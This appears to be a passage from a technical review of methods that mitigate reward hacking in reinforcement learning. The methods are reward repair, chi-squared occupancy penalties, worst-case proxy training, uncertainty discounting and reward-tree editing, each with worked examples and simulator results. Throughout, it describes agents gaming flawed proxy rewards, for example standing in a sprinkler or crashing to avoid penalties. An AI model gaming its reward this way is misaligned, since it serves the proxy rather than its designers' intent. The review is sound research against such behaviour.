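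The tomato grid shows why the extra parts matter. The hand-written reward there also rewards the robot for standing in a sprinkler, where every tomato looks watered. When trained with only the preference loss, the correction raised the reward for squares that the reference policy visited, so the robot copied that policy and never found the other tomatoes. After 1,800 labels, a reward learned from scratch gave credit for every step on a tomato square instead of only the first visit, so the robot stood on one tomato.

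The researchers compared repairing a reward with learning one from scratch, with the method of Cao and colleagues, and with staying close to the reference policy. After two rounds, repair performed best in three of the four simulators and matched learning from scratch in the traffic simulator. In a follow-up with nine runs per method, no other method significantly outperformed repair once labelling had begun. Agents trained on the repaired rewards also beat the reference policy in every simulator.

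A randomly initialised network worked about as well as the usual reference policy, because the reference only has to provide a useful contrast. The hand-written reward matters more. When the researchers replaced it with a random network in the tomato grid, the method did not recover good behaviour.

An oracle supplied all the labels. Each round used 361 in traffic and the tomato grid, 1,521 in insulin dosing and 6,241 in the pandemic simulator. A person labeling ten a minute would need more than ten hours for the pandemic simulator's labels, and every round also requires training a new agent.

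The researchers proved that once the agent's policy stops changing between rounds, it is at least as good as the reference policy. The proof assumes error-free labels based on the quality of decisions, but the experiments used noisy labels based on summed reward. The process can also stop too early under this guarantee. If the agent already beats the reference policy but the reward function scores an even better option too low, every new label is consistent with the reward function, so the error isn't corrected. In insulin dosing, a new agent trained on the repaired reward eventually got worse when training continued for much longer, so a repaired reward can still be over-optimised.

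Repair also makes a readable reward harder to read, because the correction is a neural network. In three of the four simulators, it has five hidden layers of 512 units, or more than a million weights. A person can still read the original formula, but not the sum of the formula and the correction, which the agent optimises. A small tree could represent a simple correction, such as −2 in B and 0 elsewhere. A soft tree would fit the method more easily than a threshold tree, because the three-part loss relies on gradient descent.

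### Staying close to a reference policy

Laidlaw and colleagues leave the reward as it is and penalise the agent for spending time where the reference policy rarely goes. The agent maximises

proxy return − λ × √χ², where λ = σ × √(1 − r²)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the reference policy, and r is its correlation with the true reward. The chi-squared divergence χ² compares the agent's occupancy, the share of time it spends in each situation, with the reference policy's. It equals the ratio of the agent's share to the reference policy's share, averaged over the agent's time, minus 1.

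In the example with A, B and C, σ is 0.52 and r is 0.83, so λ is about 0.29. The scores are:

| Policy | Proxy return | χ² | Score | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 1 | 1 | 0.71 | 1 |
| Reference policy | 0.52 | 0 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Stay in C | 0 | 1.04 | −0.29 | 0 |
| Stay in B | 2 | 99 | −0.84 | −1 |

Of these four policies, the method picks staying in A. If the agent can divide its time, it scores best with about 94.5% in A and 5.5% in B. The true return is then 0.89, so the penalty still allows a little exploitation.

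Laidlaw and colleagues proved a lower bound on the true return, which implies that a policy with a higher score than the reference policy also has a higher true return. For staying in A, the theorem guarantees a gain of at least 0.23, and the actual gain is 0.51. The guarantee holds only if the value of r is correct and the agent never enters a situation the reference policy never visits.

Designers have to assume a value for r because computing it requires the true reward. If the designer in this example assumed a correlation of 0.99, λ would fall to 0.07. Staying in A would then score 0.93 and staying in B 1.27, so the method would pick B.

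Developers of language models commonly use a similar penalty, but on differences in action probabilities. For a single decision the two penalties are equivalent, but in a control task small differences can add up. In the insulin simulator, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step can take the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that almost none of the possible penalties on action probabilities can provide a guarantee like theirs.

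They also prefer χ² to the more common KL divergence, which grows only with the logarithm of the ratio. An agent that stays in B spends 100 times as much of its time there as the reference policy does. If that ratio were 10,000 instead, the KL divergence would only double, from 4.6 to 9.2, while √χ² would rise from about 10 to 100.

Laidlaw and colleagues estimate the ratios by training a classifier network to distinguish the agent's behaviour from the reference policy's. Tien and colleagues had found that an agent could exploit a fixed classifier of this kind, but Laidlaw and colleagues keep retraining theirs alongside the agent.

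The table gives median true returns over five runs, where higher is better. Both penalties use χ².

| Simulator | Reference policy | Proxy alone | Penalty on actions | Penalty on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
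| Tomato grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The occupancy penalty prevented the collapse in all four simulators. It achieved about 85% of the improvement from training on the true reward in traffic and insulin dosing, but only 11% in the pandemic simulator. These results somewhat overstate how well the penalty would work in practice, because the researchers tried several penalty weights and reported the one with the best true return. A designer without the true reward could not select the weight this way.

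The method also needs a decent reference policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* points out that if the reference policy is poor, a strong penalty holds the agent near that policy's level, while a weak penalty lets the agent exploit the reward again.

This method would leave a reward tree intact and as readable as before, but the agent would optimise the tree's reward minus a penalty from the classifier. A reader would know what the penalty is for, but not how large it is at a given moment.

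### Training against the worst plausible reward

In their 2026 work on correlated proxies, Liu and colleagues train the agent to do as well as possible under the worst reward that fits what the designer knows. A reward fits if it has a fixed average and standard deviation and the assumed correlation with the proxy under the reference policy.

In the example with A, B and C, exactly two rewards meet these conditions when the average and standard deviation are those of the true reward:

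| Situation | First plausible reward | Second plausible reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.78 |
| C | 0 | 0.11 |
| B | −1 | 4.45 |

The first reward is the true one, but the agent cannot know that. Staying in B could earn 4.45 but guarantees only −1, while staying in A guarantees 0.78. The agent can guarantee the most by spending about 96% of its time in A and 4% in B, which earns 0.92 under both rewards.

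A realistic task has infinitely many plausible rewards, but Liu and colleagues found a formula for the worst case. If the proxy is rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy, the agent maximises

r × (proxy return) − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − (proxy return)²)

This is close to the occupancy penalty, but the subtraction under the square root makes the guarantee tighter. For staying in A, the guaranteed gain over the reference policy is 0.29, compared with 0.23 from the earlier theorem.

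The experiments covered the four simulators and a language model. The table compares this method with the occupancy penalty. Returns are scaled so that the reference policy scores 0, and the worst-case figures exclude situations that the reference policy never visited.

| Task | True return, occupancy penalty | True return, worst-case training | Worst case, occupancy penalty | Worst case, worst-case training |
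|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 16.9 | 12.7 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic policy | −1.0 | 1.3 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Insulin dosing | 6,000 | 6,300 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomato grid | 6.3 | 4.6 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
| Language model | 8.3 | 5.4 | −1.8 | −0.1 |

Worst-case training improved the worst case in all five tasks but lowered the true return in three of them. All the worst-case figures are below 0, so even worst-case training does not guarantee an agent that beats the reference policy. In the pandemic simulator, the agent with the occupancy penalty did worse than the reference policy, unlike in the experiments by Laidlaw and colleagues.

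Part of the improvement came from training the classifier more thoroughly. When Liu and colleagues trained the occupancy penalty's classifier the same way, the penalty's worst case improved in all four simulators. In the tomato grid it reached −1.1, slightly better than the result from worst-case training.

The method is sensitive to the assumed correlation. In the tomato grid, the true return before rescaling was 8.24 with an assumed correlation of 0.4, but 0.13 with a correlation of 0.1 and 0.16 with a correlation of 0.7. The reference policy's return was 5.96. Liu and colleagues suggest starting with a moderate value, or estimating the correlation from a sample of situations for which someone can supply the true reward.

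The linear version of the method considers only weighted sums of known features, with no negative weights. These restrictions exclude many strange rewards, so the agent can be less cautious. Liu and colleagues ran it only in traffic and the pandemic simulator, because the rewards in the other tasks used a single feature or did not suit a weighted sum. The linear version earned true returns of 16.5 in traffic and 3.7 in the pandemic simulator. Under the worst weighted sum of the proxy's own features, it scored 0.20 and 0.65, so it beat the reference policy within that narrower set of rewards. When the weighted sum used the true reward's features instead, the scores fell to −0.12 and −0.17.

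Liu and colleagues also computed the worst-case weights for agents trained in other ways. In the pandemic task, the weights for the agent trained with the occupancy penalty were 0.95 on political cost, 0.92 on the level of restrictions, 0.08 on smooth changes and 0.02 on infections. The proxy reward leaves out political cost, so a designer who saw these weights would have good reason to add it. However, political cost has a weight only because someone had already included it among the candidate features, and the weights depend on how the features are scaled. Liu and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether such weights help people revise a reward.

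### Discounting uncertain rewards

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, lowers the value of actions for which the reward looks unreliable. The agent keeps five separate estimates of each action's value, and three simulated annotators rate its reward. Its score is

score = average value / (1 + λ(ασ₁ + βσ₂))

where σ₁ measures disagreement among the five estimates and σ₂ measures disagreement among the annotators. With Singha's settings (λ = 2, α = β = 0.5), the divisor is simply 1 + σ₁ + σ₂. An action with a value of 8 and disagreements of 3 and 4 scores 1, while one with a value of 5 and disagreements of 0.2 each scores 3.6, so the agent picks the second.

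The formula works as intended only for positive values. Dividing a negative value by a larger number brings it closer to zero, so an action worth −10 with disagreements of 2 each scores −2 and beats an action worth −3 with no disagreement. In the simulated jet's landing task, where all the learned rewards are negative, the formula would favour uncertain actions.

The main test used grids with a goal worth 10 points and traps that paid 4 points in the observed reward but were bad under the true one. In the largest grid, an ordinary agent visited traps about 4,290 times in its last 100 attempts, while an agent with discounting visited them 274 times. But the agent with discounting seems to have avoided the traps without reaching the goal. The average rewards match 4 points per trap visit minus 0.1 for every other step of a 100-step attempt, with no points left over for the goal.

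In the smallest grid, the ordinary agent made about 16 trap visits. Discounting by the agent's own disagreement reduced this to 4, by the annotators' disagreement to 9, and by both to about 0. Measuring the uncertainty without discounting hardly helped.

Singha also tested two simulated walking robots. In Walker2d, discounting kept the return near 110, while other agents reached about 350. Singha attributes the higher returns to agents exploiting the simulator. This explanation is doubtful because the agents trained by Kaufmann and colleagues had returns of about 2,500 on a task of the same name.

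The method assumes that uncertainty is highest where the reward is most wrong. Singha built this assumption into the test by making one annotator's ratings five times as noisy at the traps as elsewhere. Real annotators may all make the same mistake, and a misleading feature that fits every label causes no disagreement. The extra estimates also make training take two to three times as much computation.

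Reward trees already have a measure of uncertainty, the spread of values within each leaf. Bewley and Lecue use it optimistically to choose which pairs to label. A designer could instead use it to discount each leaf once labelling ends, and the tree would be as readable as before. But a leaf based on a single recorded step, like the one in the Chase tree, has a spread of zero and would look perfectly certain, so the discount would also have to account for the number of steps in each leaf.

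### Editing a tree and choosing labels for a suspect leaf

A person who finds a fault in a reward tree can edit the tree directly. In the RoboCar tree, for example, they could remove the reward for facing away from the goal. For the robot that rams its charging dock, they could add the missing test on speed.

Studies of other readable rewards offer some evidence that hand edits can work. Liu, Li and colleagues added a speed limit to a car's temporal-logic formula, and the retrained car obeyed it. Adjusting numbers seems harder than adding a rule. In the Lunar Lander study by Muslimani and colleagues, most of the rewards that practitioners tuned without an alignment score failed. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* conjectures that revising rewards by hand is slow and ad hoc, and requires expertise that many people who know the task lack.

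Edits can also have side effects. Suppose an agent has to spend 30 steps crossing a region to reach a runway that earns 60 points. If a designer lowers the region's reward from 0 to −3 per step, the trip is worth −30. If the agent can end the attempt at once by crashing, and the learned reward doesn't penalize crashes, the agent would then do better to crash.

A leaf reward changed by hand may not last, because the revised tree algorithm grows a new tree after every batch of labels and would discard the change. Removing a misleading feature from the list or adding new labels would still affect later trees.

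The algorithm can correct a suspect leaf itself if a person adds labels that target it. In the docking example, pruning may remove the speed test because the test corrects too few labels. If it corrects three in 1,000, adding ten labels that compare a fast approach with a gentle one would raise the share from 0.3% to 1.3%, enough to keep the test. The person needs recordings of fast approaches, which an agent trained on the faulty tree would supply.

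Reward repair automates this kind of targeting, because one trajectory in every pair comes from the agent that is exploiting the reward. In a simple case with n options, a single comparison between the overrated option and the reference policy's choice is enough to find the best option. Randomly chosen pairs would take n/2 comparisons on average just to include the overrated option, which is 50 labels instead of one when there are 100 options. Such comparisons show which behaviour is overrated. A reader of the tree can also see which leaf is responsible and ask for pairs that differ mainly in the missing feature.

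### Which remedies keep the reward readable

| Remedy | What it depends on | Main cost | Can a person still read what the agent optimises? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward repair | An informative first reward and accurate labels | Hundreds or thousands of labels and a new agent per round | No, because the correction is a network |
| Occupancy penalty | A decent reference policy and an assumed correlation | Training a classifier, and smaller gains if the reference policy is poor | Only the reward, not the penalty |
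| Worst-case training | The same, plus a list of features for the linear version | More classifier training and sometimes a lower true return | Only in the linear version, as feature weights |
| Uncertainty discounting | Disagreement where the reward is wrong | Two to three times the training cost | Not as tested, but yes if each leaf has a fixed discount |
| Editing a tree | A reader who finds the fault | Expert time and a new training run | Yes |
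| Labels for a suspect leaf | A reader who finds the leaf, and recordings that show the problem | A few more labels and a new training run | Yes, if the new tree stays small |

The last two remedies keep the reward readable but only correct faults that someone has noticed. The occupancy penalty also gives some protection against unnoticed faults, and it works with any reward, including a tree. A designer could therefore start with a strong penalty and relax it in stages, labelling the new behaviour and regrowing the tree each time. The agent would then reach unfamiliar situations gradually, and a person could correct the reward at each stage.
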